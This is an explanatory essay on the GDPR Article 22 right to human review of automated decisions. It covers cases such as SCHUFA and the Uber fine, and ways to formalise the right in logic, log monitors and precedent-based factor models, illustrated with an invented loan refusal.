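# The right to human intervention in automated decisions: formal models and machine checking

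## What the right is, and what it would mean for a machine to check it

The right to human intervention in automated decisions lets people ask for a human to review an important decision that a computer system has made about them. Lenders, employers, public offices and online platforms use such systems to refuse credit, sift job applications or suspend accounts, often without any employee looking at the file. The best-known version of the right is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). In the GDPR, the data subject is the person whose data an organisation processes and about whom it decides. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it owes the duties that come with the right.

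Much of the right consists of conditions, exceptions, a request and a deadline, which are well suited to a computer. Some of its terms are much harder to formalise, including "significantly", "necessary" and "human intervention" itself. Whether a program can check that a controller has respected the right depends on which of these parts is being checked and on what "checking" means.

### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

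The basic rule, in paragraph 1, gives the data subject the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The rule expressly includes profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, for instance to predict whether they will repay a debt. Recital 71, an explanatory statement that precedes the articles and lacks their binding force, gives some guidance on how serious the effect must be. Its examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. Lawyers still dispute whether paragraph 1 bans such decisions or only lets people object to them, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes.

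Paragraph 2 lifts the rule in three situations. Point (a) covers decisions necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the data subject and the controller. Point (b) covers decisions that EU or member state law authorises, provided that the same law lays down suitable safeguards. Point (c) covers decisions based on the data subject's explicit consent.

Under paragraph 3, a controller that relies on the exceptions for contract or consent must take suitable measures to protect the person. These must include at least the right to obtain human intervention on the controller's part, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Paragraph 3 does not cover point (b), which applies where a law authorises the decision. That law has to supply the safeguards, and Article 22 does not require human review to be one of them. Recital 71 is wider, attaching human intervention to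 permitted automated decisions "in any case" and adding an explanation of the decision, which paragraph 3 leaves out. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, call point (b) vaguely drafted and report that member states have taken different approaches to it. Anyone who translates the right into logic therefore has to choose which reading to formalise.

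Regulators enforce paragraph 3. In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the food delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million. It found several violations, including that the company relied on the contract exception for automated decisions about its riders without putting the required safeguards in place.

It is less clear how the safeguards fit together. Lazcoz and de Hert read human intervention as a minimum step towards the paragraph's real aim of letting people contest the decision. But the right to contest is itself "barely articulated" in the regulation, as *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) notes, quoting Kaminski and Urban. Article 22 does not describe what the reviewer has to do or what would make a challenge succeed.

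Under paragraph 4, even a decision that falls under one of the exceptions must not rest on special categories of personal data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, unless the person has explicitly consented to the use of those data or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases, suitable safeguards must be in place. The four paragraphs therefore contain a rule, exceptions to the rule, a limit on those exceptions, and exceptions to that limit.

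The deadline for answering a request under Article 22 comes from Article 12(3), which covers all requests under Articles 15 to 22. The controller must tell the data subject, without undue delay and within one month of receiving the request, what action it has taken. It may extend this period by two months if the complexity or number of requests makes that necessary. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *How long does an organisation have to respond to my access request?* that a controller extending the deadline for a request to see one's data must announce this, with reasons, within the first month, but needs nobody's permission. If the controller decides not to act, Article 12(4) also gives it a month to explain why and to tell the data subject that they can complain to the regulator or go to court.

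This is the text as the EU adopted it. The United Kingdom has since replaced its own version of Article 22. A wider EU reform of the GDPR was still waiting for the European Parliament's position in October 2026, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026).

### An invented loan case

In this invented case, a lender's system refuses Ana's loan application on 1 March. No employee takes part, and the lender does not disclose this in its refusal letter. Ana makes an access request under the GDPR, asking to see what data the lender holds about her and how it uses the data. On 9 March the lender discloses that the refusal was automated. On 10 March Ana asks for a human review and sends a payslip. On 2 April an employee with authority to change the result opens her file for 40 seconds and confirms the refusal. The lender tells Ana the same day.

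Ana's refusal is close to the example in Recital 71, so few lawyers would doubt that it affects her significantly. The lender would most naturally rely on point (a), the contract exception. That exception requires the automated decision to be necessary for entering into the contract, and Ana could answer that the lender could employ people to read applications instead. If the exception does apply, paragraph 3 entitles her to the review she asks for. The lender then has a month, until 10 April, and meets that deadline by replying after 23 days. It is much harder to say whether 40 seconds with a file amounts to human intervention.

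### Involvement, intervention and oversight

Lawyers and regulators use "human intervention" to mean different things. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention", and a few lines later uses "human intervention" for the review that a person can request afterwards. The Dutch data protection authority's consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) uses the phrase in the first sense, for a person's part in making the decision. A formula needs a separate term for each meaning.

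Human involvement is a person's part in making the decision before it takes effect. Article 22 applies when it is absent. *AllotNet* (2026) presents a model for allocating humanitarian aid and states a rule that requires human involvement in rejections. The model may queue cases for human review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". In Lazcoz and de Hert's terms, this keeps a human in the loop.

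Human intervention, in the narrower sense, is a review of an automated decision by a person acting for the controller, at the data subject's request, after the decision has taken effect. Lazcoz and de Hert illustrate the contrast with two examples from the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on artificial intelligence. Only a human may reject an application for social security benefits, but a system may reject a credit card application as long as human review is possible afterwards. They cite the researcher Reuben Binns, who has pointed out that this later review places the burden on the person affected, and people with more resources are better placed to carry it. It also leaves errors in people's favour uncorrected, since nobody who wrongly receives a loan will ask for a review.

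Human oversight concerns the system as a whole. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires it for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes oversight in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) as measures to minimise harm to individuals during and after a system's operation. These include training against excessive trust in the system, a maximum workload for each shift, authority to halt the whole system, and regular sampling of past decisions. An organisation could do all of this well and still ignore Ana's request. Article 86 of the AI Act does give individuals a right, but it differs from a right to have a person review the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes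 it as a right to an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

In Ana's case, timing distinguishes human intervention from human involvement. The employee who opens her file on 2 April may or may not provide human intervention, but cannot supply the human involvement that was missing on 1 March. Lazcoz and de Hert also separate the two at the moment when the decision produces its effect on the person.

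### Similar rights elsewhere

Other legal systems have related rights, which differ in substance. *The right to human decision*, a paper on the website of the International Conference on Machine Learning, distinguishes three main forms: a right to contest an AI's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human decision-maker, and a right to exclude machines from certain kinds of decision. It lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed some version. Much of this endorsement comes in ethics guidelines that no court enforces.

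Binding law on human intervention in automated decisions is older than the current interest in AI. Shany traces the idea to a French statute of 1978 in *From digital rights to international human rights*. The EU adopted a version of it in a 1995 directive, which the GDPR later replaced. According to Lazcoz and de Hert, the 1995 version was rarely enforced and easy to circumvent.

| Instrument | What it provides | Described by |
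|---|---|---|
| French data-processing law, 1978 | A ban on relying solely on automated profiling in certain decisions about human conduct | Shany |
| EU Data Protection Directive, 1995 | A right to opt out of automated decisions with legal or significant effects | Shany |
| EU law enforcement directive, 2016 | A ban, unless a law authorises the decision and guarantees at least human intervention | Lazcoz and de Hert |
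| Council of Europe Convention 108+, 2018 | A right not to be subject to a significant automated decision without having one's views considered | Shany |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, 2021 | A right to demand an explanation and to reject a solely automated decision with significant impact | Shany |
| White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2022 (not binding) | A possibility of opting out in favour of a human alternative | Shany |

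Both the GDPR and the law enforcement directive let a national law authorise automated decisions, but the directive requires that law to guarantee human intervention, while Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR requires only "suitable measures". Encodings of the two rules that looked almost identical would therefore give different answers about whether the national law must guarantee human intervention for a taxpayer, under the GDPR, and for a suspect, under the directive.

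The form of the right also determines what information a program needs to check it. For a ban, the program needs only the decision and how it was made. For an opt-out, it must also find the data subject's choice and match it to the decision. For a right to contest, it must check that a decision, a request, a review and an answer occurred in that order. Article 22 combines a right to contest with a rule that lawyers read either as a ban or as a right to object, so a full model of it must include most of these elements.

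### Formulas, predicates and rules

Formalising a legal rule means translating it into formulas, which are expressions with a fixed grammar and meaning. A predicate is a property or relation that is either true or false of given things. For example, *Solely(d)* can stand for "decision *d* is solely automated", where the variable *d* is a placeholder for any decision. Predicates are joined by the connectives ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or"), ¬ ("not") and → ("if … then"). The sign ∀ means "for every", and ∃ means "there is at least one".

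With these, the part of Article 22(3) that concerns human intervention becomes a single line:

```
∀d ( Solely(d) ∧ Significant(d) ∧ (Contract(d) ∨ Consent(d)) → ReviewOnRequest(d) )
```

The formula means that, for every decision, if it is solely automated, has a legal or similarly significant effect, and falls under the exception for contract or for consent, the controller must provide a human review if the data subject asks for one. A formula of this kind, with conditions on the left of the arrow and a conclusion on the right, is a rule. To apply this rule, we replace the variable with a particular decision. Let *r* be the refusal of 1 March. If *Solely(r)*, *Significant(r)* and *Contract(r)* are all true, *ReviewOnRequest(r)* follows mechanically, without further judgement about Ana or her lender.

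Whoever wrote the line made two decisions that are easy to miss. The first was to express a duty as an ordinary predicate, as though "must provide a review" were a property like "is solely automated". Deontic logic, which has operators for obligation, permission and prohibition, separates the duty from its performance, so a model can represent a lender that owes a review and fails to give one. The second was to leave out what follows if the refusal falls under neither contract nor consent. In that case, the rule doesn't determine whether the lender owes a review. Many rule-based programs, however, treat whatever they cannot derive as false, and such a program would report that Ana has no right to a review. Lawyers argue about this kind of inference from silence, but here the choice of software would settle the question without anyone noticing.

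### Three senses of "machine-checkable"

Checking the right to human intervention by program may mean proving something about the rules themselves, which requires no facts about any lender. A theorem prover, a program that searches for or verifies proofs, takes the formulas and establishes what follows from them, or whether they contradict one another. For example, one could ask whether everyone subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects has a right to human intervention under paragraph 3. They do not, and a program that searches for counterexamples would find two kinds: decisions that a national law authorises under point (b), and decisions that fit no exception. On a literal reading, then, a person whom a controller has treated unlawfully lacks the review that a person treated lawfully can demand. A lawyer would probably reply that the first person has something better,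 because the decision should never have been made. Still, the text does contain this gap, and it is easy to miss when reading one paragraph at a time.

The other question of this type is whether the rules are consistent. If a national law ordered a benefits office to make automated decisions based on health data, with no safeguards, that law and paragraph 4 would together require the office both to make those decisions and not to make them. A prover can find such a conflict before the office handles any applications.

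The claim may also mean that a program can work out the legal result of a given case. The input is then the rules plus a list of facts, and the output is a conclusion such as "the lender owes Ana a review". Benefit calculators and tax software work in roughly this way. For Ana's case, the user would have to enter that the refusal was solely automated, that it affected her significantly, that the contract exception covered it and that she made a request on 10 March. The program handles all four entries alike, but only the request is a plain event with a date. The other three are legal classifications, and at least one of them, whether an automated refusal was necessary for the contract, is open to serious argument.

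A controller or a regulator is more likely to want the remaining kind of check, which compares an organisation's records with the rules. A program called a monitor reads an event log, which is a time-stamped record of actions. A simple monitor could check that every request has a reply to the same person, about the same decision, within one month of receipt. Run on the lender's log, it would find the request of 10 March and the reply of 2 April and report no violation. It could do the same for a million requests, which no human auditor could. If the lender's software records when files are opened and closed, the monitor would also find that an employee had the file open for 40 seconds. An ordinary log would not show whether the employee looked at the payslip.

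These checks have different requirements, but each is only as reliable as the formalisation and facts that people supply. A proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the formulas, which may not match the law. For example, someone formalising the law who followed Recital 71 and added the law-based exception to the rule above could validly prove that human review is available under every exception. A benefits claimant who relied on that proof might find that the national statute offers something else.

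Errors in the facts are harder to see from outside. Suppose the lender records the refusal as a human decision because an employee sends out each day's letters. *Solely(r)* is then false, no duty arises, and every later check passes. The person who made the record might even believe it is honest. But according to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), a decision is still solely automated if a person routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result. The record can therefore be legally wrong even though an employee took part.

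Better logging would help with some of this, but not where lawyers are unsure what the fact is supposed to be. A research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law starts from the observation that legal scholarship has no consistent account of which interest the rules on human intervention protect. According to the project's description, one cannot reliably tell when human judgement is missing without knowing why it is irreplaceable. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl considers purposes ranging from accurate decisions to individual dignity, concludes that the right has failed on all of them, and proposes other ways to involve people before, after and above the individual decision.

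The formula depends on the purpose of the review, which is disputed. If the purpose is accuracy, an encoder might define the review as a fresh assessment that takes the payslip into account. If the purpose is to have a person with authority answer for the result, the employee's confirmation on 2 April may come closer to being enough. Two monitors could use different thresholds, neither of which appears in the GDPR. One that accepts any review in which an authorised employee opens the file and records an outcome would pass Ana's lender. One that requires at least five minutes with the file would report a violation.

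## When the right applies: "decision", "solely automated" and "significant effect"

Ana has a right to a human review only if her refusal falls within Article 22 in the first place. The test comes from the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the company involved. The Court divides paragraph 1 into three conditions: a decision, sole reliance on automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect. Since all of them have to hold, the scope of the right is a conjunction:

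```
InScope(d)      ↔  Decision(d) ∧ Solely(d) ∧ Significant(d)
Significant(d)  ↔  LegalEffect(d) ∨ SimilarEffect(d)
```

The sign ↔ means "exactly when". Each predicate calls for different evidence.

*LegalEffect(d)* is often the easiest to establish. A refused benefit, a tax bill or a fine changes a person's legal position, and the statute behind it will usually show how. *SimilarEffect(d)* requires evidence about the person's life. The UK's replacement for Article 22 keeps the same three conditions. In its draft guidance on the replacement, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests looking at effects on finances, employment, health, education, housing, essential services, reputation, behaviour and choices. A video service's recommendations would typically not qualify. The ICO also warns that similar decisions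 can affect some people significantly and others not, so evidence about the lender's system in general may not show how the refusal affected Ana.

The useful evidence for *Solely(d)* is a record of who saw the case, when they saw it, and what they could change. Human involvement must come before the decision takes effect, but the ICO does not count designing the system, which is too early, or typing in the data. A spot check does not count as involvement in the cases that nobody checked. It is harder to say how thorough the involvement must be to count as "meaningful", and the same question arises for the review that Ana requests afterwards.

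Checking *Decision(d)* requires a description of the whole process that shows which step settled the matter and whether that step evaluated anyone. In the ICO's example, a business accepts only certain payment cards. Its system does not make a decision when it rejects a card, because it only applies a rule that people set earlier. A lettings platform does make a decision when it analyses applicants' rental history and behaviour and then blocks some of them.

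### Locating the decision

A rule that begins "for every decision *d*" assumes that somebody has already identified the decision. In the SCHUFA case, the parties disputed what counted as the decision. SCHUFA is a German company that supplies lenders with a score, a number estimating how likely a person is to repay. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman, referred to as OQ in the judgment, the lender refused her a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual elements and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also maintained that its clients made the actual decisions.

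On that view, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. The German court hearing her case pointed out that SCHUFA would not owe her the information the GDPR requires about automated decisions, because it would not have made one. The lender did not have the information, so it could not supply it.

The CJEU held that the score is itself a decision when it plays "a determining role" in whether a bank grants credit. It pointed to Recital 71, under which a decision "may include a measure", and to the gap in protection that a narrower reading would leave. It also relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, which also showed that the score had a significant effect. The Court described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies without individuals having to invoke it.

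Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, had argued for a broad reading a few months earlier. They take the phrase "locating decisions" from Binns and Veale, and illustrate the problem with a tool that finds similar past cases for an official who decides on welfare benefits. The official makes the final decision, but nothing in the text of Article 22 limits "decision" to the last step. They also present the counterargument that the EU legislature wrote "solely" for a reason, and that the word would exclude little if every automated recommendation were itself a decision. The Court's requirement of a determining role partly answers this, since a score that a bank treats as one consideration among many would not meet it.

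For a formal model, the judgment means that a single variable is not enough. Let *s* be a score and *r* the refusal that follows it. If a bank employee properly considers the application, *Solely(r)* is false, but *Solely(s)* is still true. The model needs a rule that connects the two:

```
Score(s) ∧ DeterminingRole(s, r) → Decision(s)
```

A bank's records could show how often it refuses applicants with low scores. If it refuses 96 of every 100, that suggests heavy reliance on the score, though employees might have refused the same people anyway because of unpaid debts in their files. The refusal rate for applicants with low scores but otherwise good files would be more informative. Even then, someone would have to decide how much reliance is enough, because the Court gave no percentage for "almost all cases".

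Ana's lender used its own system, so there is one decision and one controller. If it had bought a score from an agency, the agency's score and the lender's response to her application could each count as the decision. Having an employee at the lender read her application carefully would not by itself take the agency's score outside Article 22.

### The Uber decision

The decision was easier to identify in a case against Uber, where software switched off drivers' accounts. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000, the second-largest fine so far under the GDPR. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

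The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the Dutch authority's findings about the years 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when they detected suspected fraud or when customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, lists unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them among the signs of fraud. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

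The French regulator CNIL, which cooperated in the investigation, explains the reasoning in *Automated decisions* (2026). The deactivations were solely automated because no human took part in the decisions. They affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account cannot carry passengers or earn money through the platform. Because no human was involved, the Dutch authority did not need to decide how much human involvement would have been enough.

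Uber disputes the decision on several grounds, which bear on different parts of the formula. In a statement in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it said that the authority had examined "historic policies" that it discontinued years ago. That may matter for the fine, but it does not change whether the predicates were true at the time. Uber also told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, which is relevant to whether their effect was significant. It said that it had never automated permanent deactivations, which, if correct, would make *Solely(d)* false for the most serious cases. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports instead that Uber "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently by automated means alone. Finally, Uber argued that the fine was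 disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, but that number does not affect whether any one of those drivers was within Article 22.

Uber has appealed, and in October 2026 the European Data Protection Board noted that there was still no final court decision. A court may therefore revise the regulator's findings. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) describes an earlier case over the automated dismissal of Uber drivers, in which the company failed to comply with an April 2023 ruling and incurred €584,000 in penalty payments.

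The ratings cases also show that "decision" can be read in more than one way. One lawyer might say that people at Uber chose a minimum rating and a computer applied it, much like the business that rejects certain payment cards. Another might say that the system evaluated each driver from many customers' opinions. The Dutch authority's finding fits the second reading better, but the wording of Article 22 does not rule out the first.

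### Open texture

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called this feature of legal language open texture, meaning that the wording of a term does not settle how it applies to every new case. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, toy cars or a tank installed as a war memorial. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026), which proposes a legal AI system whose reasoning a program can check, explains that Hart distinguished a core of settled meaning from a surrounding "penumbra of doubt".

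Adding definitions does not solve the problem. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) points out that bicycles and baby strollers may fit a definition of "vehicle", yet banning them from a park may seem unreasonable. In Hart's account, courts settle the meaning gradually, and each decision gives later courts another case to compare with.

"Similarly significantly affects" also has a core of clear cases. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, while few people would say a film recommendation qualifies. A shop's refusal to let someone pay for €60 headphones in instalments is a borderline case.

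The simplest way to handle such a term in a formal system is to leave it as an input. A person enters whether the effect on Ana was significant, and the program stores the answer with the person's name and reasons, then calculates the rest. Heydari and Leowald take a version of this approach. For matters such as deadlines, their design would guarantee that the result follows from the formalised rules. For open-textured terms, it would guarantee only that the argument covers every required step and that the steps connect, and it would mark where someone used judgement.

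A designer could also use smaller questions from the ICO's list to help a person judge whether a decision has a similarly significant effect, but the person would still have to make that judgement. The ICO says only that a decision affecting someone's finances, housing or employment *may* have a significant effect. A rule such as *AffectsFinances(d) → SimilarEffect(d)* would go further than this guidance by treating every decision that affects someone's finances as having such an effect.

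Leaving the predicate as an input makes clear that the program does not determine whether it holds. Two employees could therefore give opposite answers about identical refusals, and the program would accept both.

### Rival readings as arguments

Computational models of argument keep the reasons for each answer. *Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation* (Araszkiewicz, 2024) proposes a structured record of a court's decision about the meaning of a term. The record contains the winning and losing interpretations, the kinds of argument behind each, and the principle the court used to choose between them. In one example, a Polish tax case, the tax authority took the phrase "incurring the cost" to mean actually incurring the cost. A company argued that documenting the cost and entering it in the books was enough, and the company won, even though the literal wording gave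 the authority some support.

To let a program evaluate such a dispute, a modeller can draw the arguments as points and connect them with arrows for attacks. On a cautious version of the method, the program accepts an argument only if nothing attacks it or if accepted arguments defeat everything that does. The dispute over OQ's score would look like this:

- *Narrow*: only the bank's refusal is a decision.
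- *Broad*: the score is a decision too. This and *Narrow* attack each other.
- *Gap*: the narrow reading leaves OQ unable to get an explanation from anyone. This attacks *Narrow*.
- *Empty*: the broad reading leaves "solely" with nothing to exclude. This attacks *Broad*.
- *Limit*: only scores with a determining role count, so "solely" still excludes many cases. This attacks *Empty*.

If the model contains only *Narrow* and *Broad*, the program cannot choose between them. Adding *Gap* and *Empty* makes it reject both readings, although a court would have to pick one. Adding *Limit*, which defeats *Empty*, leaves *Broad* as the only reading. The outcome therefore depends on whether somebody thought of *Limit* and entered it. The program does not test whether *Limit* is a good argument or whether a better one is missing.

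Araszkiewicz gives standard questions for challenging an appeal to an earlier case, which can help in finding missing arguments. The questions are whether the shared feature is relevant, what differs between the cases, whether a closer case lacks the element taken from the earlier case, how senior the court was, and whether the decision is final. A lawyer who cited the Uber decision today would have difficulty answering the last question.

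### Reasoning from precedents

Unlike the argument diagram, a model of precedent can show when past court decisions require a particular answer. It describes each case as a set of factors, which are legally relevant fact patterns that favour one side. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) describes this approach in CATO, a program whose factors inspired several later formal models.

For refusals of credit, an encoder might choose two factors in favour of a significant effect. *Credit* means the decision denies the person credit, and *recorded* means the refusal goes on a file that other lenders can see. Three factors would count against one: the sum is *small*, similar credit is easily available *elsewhere*, and the person can *reapply* within days.

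Earlier cases then bind later ones by an a fortiori rule, from the Latin for "with stronger reason". Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, explain the version known as the result model, which comes from the philosopher John Horty. A new case must have the same outcome as a precedent if it has all the factors that supported that outcome, and no opposing factors that the precedent lacked. Let *For(p)* and *Against(p)* be the factors for and against a significant effect in the precedent *p*, let *n* be the new case, and let ⊆ mean "is contained in":

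```
p was significant, so n is too, if:
    For(p) ⊆ For(n)   and   Against(n) ⊆ Against(p)

p was not significant, so n is not either, if:
    Against(p) ⊆ Against(n)   and   For(n) ⊆ For(p)
```

Suppose that the case base contains SCHUFA and two invented cases. In SCHUFA, *credit* favoured finding a significant effect and no factor weighed against it, since the Court mentioned neither the size of OQ's loan nor her alternatives. The effect was significant. In the sofa case, a shop refused to let a customer pay in instalments. The factors *credit* and *recorded* favoured a significant effect, *small* and *elsewhere* weighed against it, and the court found the effect significant. In the headphones case, *credit* favoured a significant effect, *small*, *elsewhere* and *reapply* weighed against it, and the court found no significant effect.

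Ana's refusal, as first described, has the factor *credit* and no known opposing factor. The other rows change her facts to show when the precedents no longer decide the case.

| Ana's refusal | For | Against | Significant? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | credit | none | Yes | Same factors as SCHUFA |
| Version 2 | credit, recorded | small | Yes | Stronger than the sofa case |
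| Version 3 | credit | small | Open | No precedent applies |
| Version 4 | credit | small, elsewhere, reapply | No | Same factors as the headphones case |
| Version 5 | credit, recorded | small, elsewhere, reapply | Open | No precedent applies |

In version 2, every point that favoured the sofa customer also favours Ana, and one of the points against that customer is missing, so if the sofa refusal was significant, hers must be too. Version 3 looks similar, but a court could decide it either way. Ana's lawyer could cite SCHUFA, and the lender would answer that her loan was small. The lawyer could then cite the sofa case, which also involved a small sum, and the lender would answer that the sofa refusal went on a file and Ana's did not. Both replies are legitimate ways to distinguish a precedent. In version 5, *recorded* distinguishes Ana's refusal from the headphones case, and *reapply* distinguishes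 it from the sofa case.

If the lender's file does not show whether other lenders can see the refusal, the factor *recorded* is absent. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* notes that in factor models of this kind, the absence of a factor is generally not a reason to find for the other side. An encoder who thinks a confidential refusal is less serious has to add a separate factor for it.

Horty's reason model is a richer version of the model that also uses the reasons courts give. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines it formally. Each precedent includes the factors that the judge considered sufficient for the outcome. If the judge in the sofa case wrote that the refusal of credit was enough by itself to outweigh the small sum and the alternatives, the precedent would no longer depend on *recorded*, and version 3 would become significant.

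These five factors allow sixteen possible kinds of credit refusal. The three precedents settle six of them under the result model. Under the reason model they settle nine, assuming the judge in the headphones case relied on all three opposing factors. Heydari and Leowald expect the unsettled area to shrink as courts decide more cases, and they suggest the law's most and least checkable parts may eventually converge.

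That seems right as long as the list of factors stays the same. But if lenders start offering a smaller loan whenever they refuse a larger one, that adds a factor against significance and doubles the possible refusals to 32. Under the reason model, the same precedents settle only ten of them. Businesses keep changing their products, so courts may never settle every possible refusal.

Precedents can also conflict. If another court found no significant effect on the facts of version 2, Ana's refusal would have to be both significant and not significant. Di Florio and colleagues resolve such conflicts by adding dates and a hierarchy of courts to the logic. In their example, six earlier cases are relevant to a new one. Two don't count because they come from county courts, which do not bind other courts, and a third doesn't because the UK Supreme Court later overruled it. Where precedents still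 conflict, the more recent decision of the higher court should prevail.

Their model follows English common law. In civil-law countries, which include most EU member states, earlier decisions are generally persuasive but not binding, as Araszkiewicz points out. But national courts must follow the CJEU's interpretation of the GDPR, so SCHUFA is a much firmer basis for an answer than a local court's ruling about a sofa. For version 2, a program used in a civil-law country should report that a court has found a significant effect in a weaker case, and leave the conclusion to a person.

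The Uber case could become a useful precedent of this kind. Its factors would include the loss of income, which favours finding a significant effect, and, if Uber is right about the temporary suspensions, their short duration, which weighs against it. If the courts uphold the finding that those suspensions were significant, another platform could not avoid Article 22 just by showing that its suspensions are equally short. Until then, an encoder should mark the decision as under appeal.

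The model still has open texture, because someone has to decide whether a loan of €900 is *small*. This question is narrower than whether a refusal "similarly significantly affects" Ana, and two people are more likely to agree on it, but the answer is an input to the logic, not something it derives.

### Does encoding freeze the law?

Each of these methods stores somebody's reading of the law in software. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt objects that turning law into code makes the reading of the code's creators final, which removes the room for dispute that legal language leaves. With an ordinary statute, the legislature writes the words, courts settle disputes about their meaning, and officials apply them to particular cases. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (Sileno, 2024) quotes Hildebrandt's warning that code-driven law will "fold enactment, interpretation and application into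 one stroke".

A company that encoded Article 22 in 2022, before the SCHUFA judgment, could reasonably have defined a decision as the final answer to a customer. Its program would then have treated every credit score as preparation, and testing against that definition would not have revealed the error. The judgment also requires national laws that authorise automated decisions to provide for human intervention. The wording of Article 22 does not include this requirement, so an encoding that followed the text would have missed it too.

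Sileno accepts that current technology has these problems, but denies that they are inevitable. The reply is to keep enactment, interpretation and application apart in the design of the system, and to build in ways for people to appeal its decisions and for courts to overrule them. For Article 22, this could mean three separate layers:

```
Rule:            InScope(d) ↔ Decision(d) ∧ Solely(d) ∧ Significant(d)
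Interpretation:  Score(s) ∧ DeterminingRole(s, r) → Decision(s)
                 [source: CJEU, 7 December 2023]
Facts:           SCHUFA sent score s to the bank on this date;
                 the bank refused the loan on that date
```

After the judgment, an editor would add the middle entry and leave the rule unchanged. A change in the legislation would affect the top layer. For example, the European Commission's November 2025 reform proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions for permitted processing, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

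The layers help with old cases only if the organisation has stored the facts as well as its legal conclusion. OQ complained about SCHUFA in 2018, five years before the Court ruled. A company that had recorded only "no decision made" for its scores from that time could not apply the new interpretation to them. However, storing the facts can conflict with the GDPR, which forbids organisations to keep identifiable personal data for longer than they need it.

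Separate layers make it easy to correct an interpretation, but somebody has to notice the error first. Courts develop the law through disputes, and OQ's case reached the CJEU only because she persisted after the regulator in Hesse rejected her complaint. If thousands of applicants receive a message from a program that Article 22 does not apply to them, most will probably believe it, and the question may never reach a judge. Sileno's conceptual, untested proposal for appeals within the system would have to cover this classification as well as the loan decision. In version 3 of her case, Ana would need to be able to see and challenge the lender's entry of her loan as *small*.

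## The rule and its exceptions

If a decision falls within Article 22, the next step is to work out whether the controller could lawfully automate it and what the controller owes the person afterwards. In ordinary logic, a formula for the general rule in paragraph 1 has to mention everything that could stop it from applying:

```
∀d ( Significant(d) ∧ ¬Contract(d) ∧ ¬Law(d) ∧ ¬Consent(d) → Forbidden(d) )
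```

Anyone applying this formula must first show that none of the three exceptions holds. If a legislature added a fourth, the encoder would have to rewrite the formula. Lawyers usually start from the general rule and set it aside if someone establishes an exception. Defeasible deontic logic works the same way and can also express duties and permissions.

### Defeasible deontic logic

A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a ranking of the rules. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses such a theory to govern a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube across a nine-cell grid.

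Facts are statements that the program treats as true, such as "the sign is green". The conclusion of a strict rule, written with →, always follows from its conditions. For example, *LegalEffect(d) → Significant(d)* is strict because any legal effect is enough for Article 22. The conclusion of a defeasible rule, written with ⇒, follows unless a stronger rule defeats it. One of the robot's defeasible rules forbids the cube from entering the centre cell, and another permits it to enter when a sign is green. The ranking, which logicians call the superiority relation, places the permission above the ban, so the cube may enter when a sign is green without any change to the ban.

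A conclusion can carry a deontic operator: [O] for an obligation, [F] for a prohibition and [P] for a permission. *[O] ReviewOnRequest(r)* means that the lender must review refusal *r* if Ana asks.

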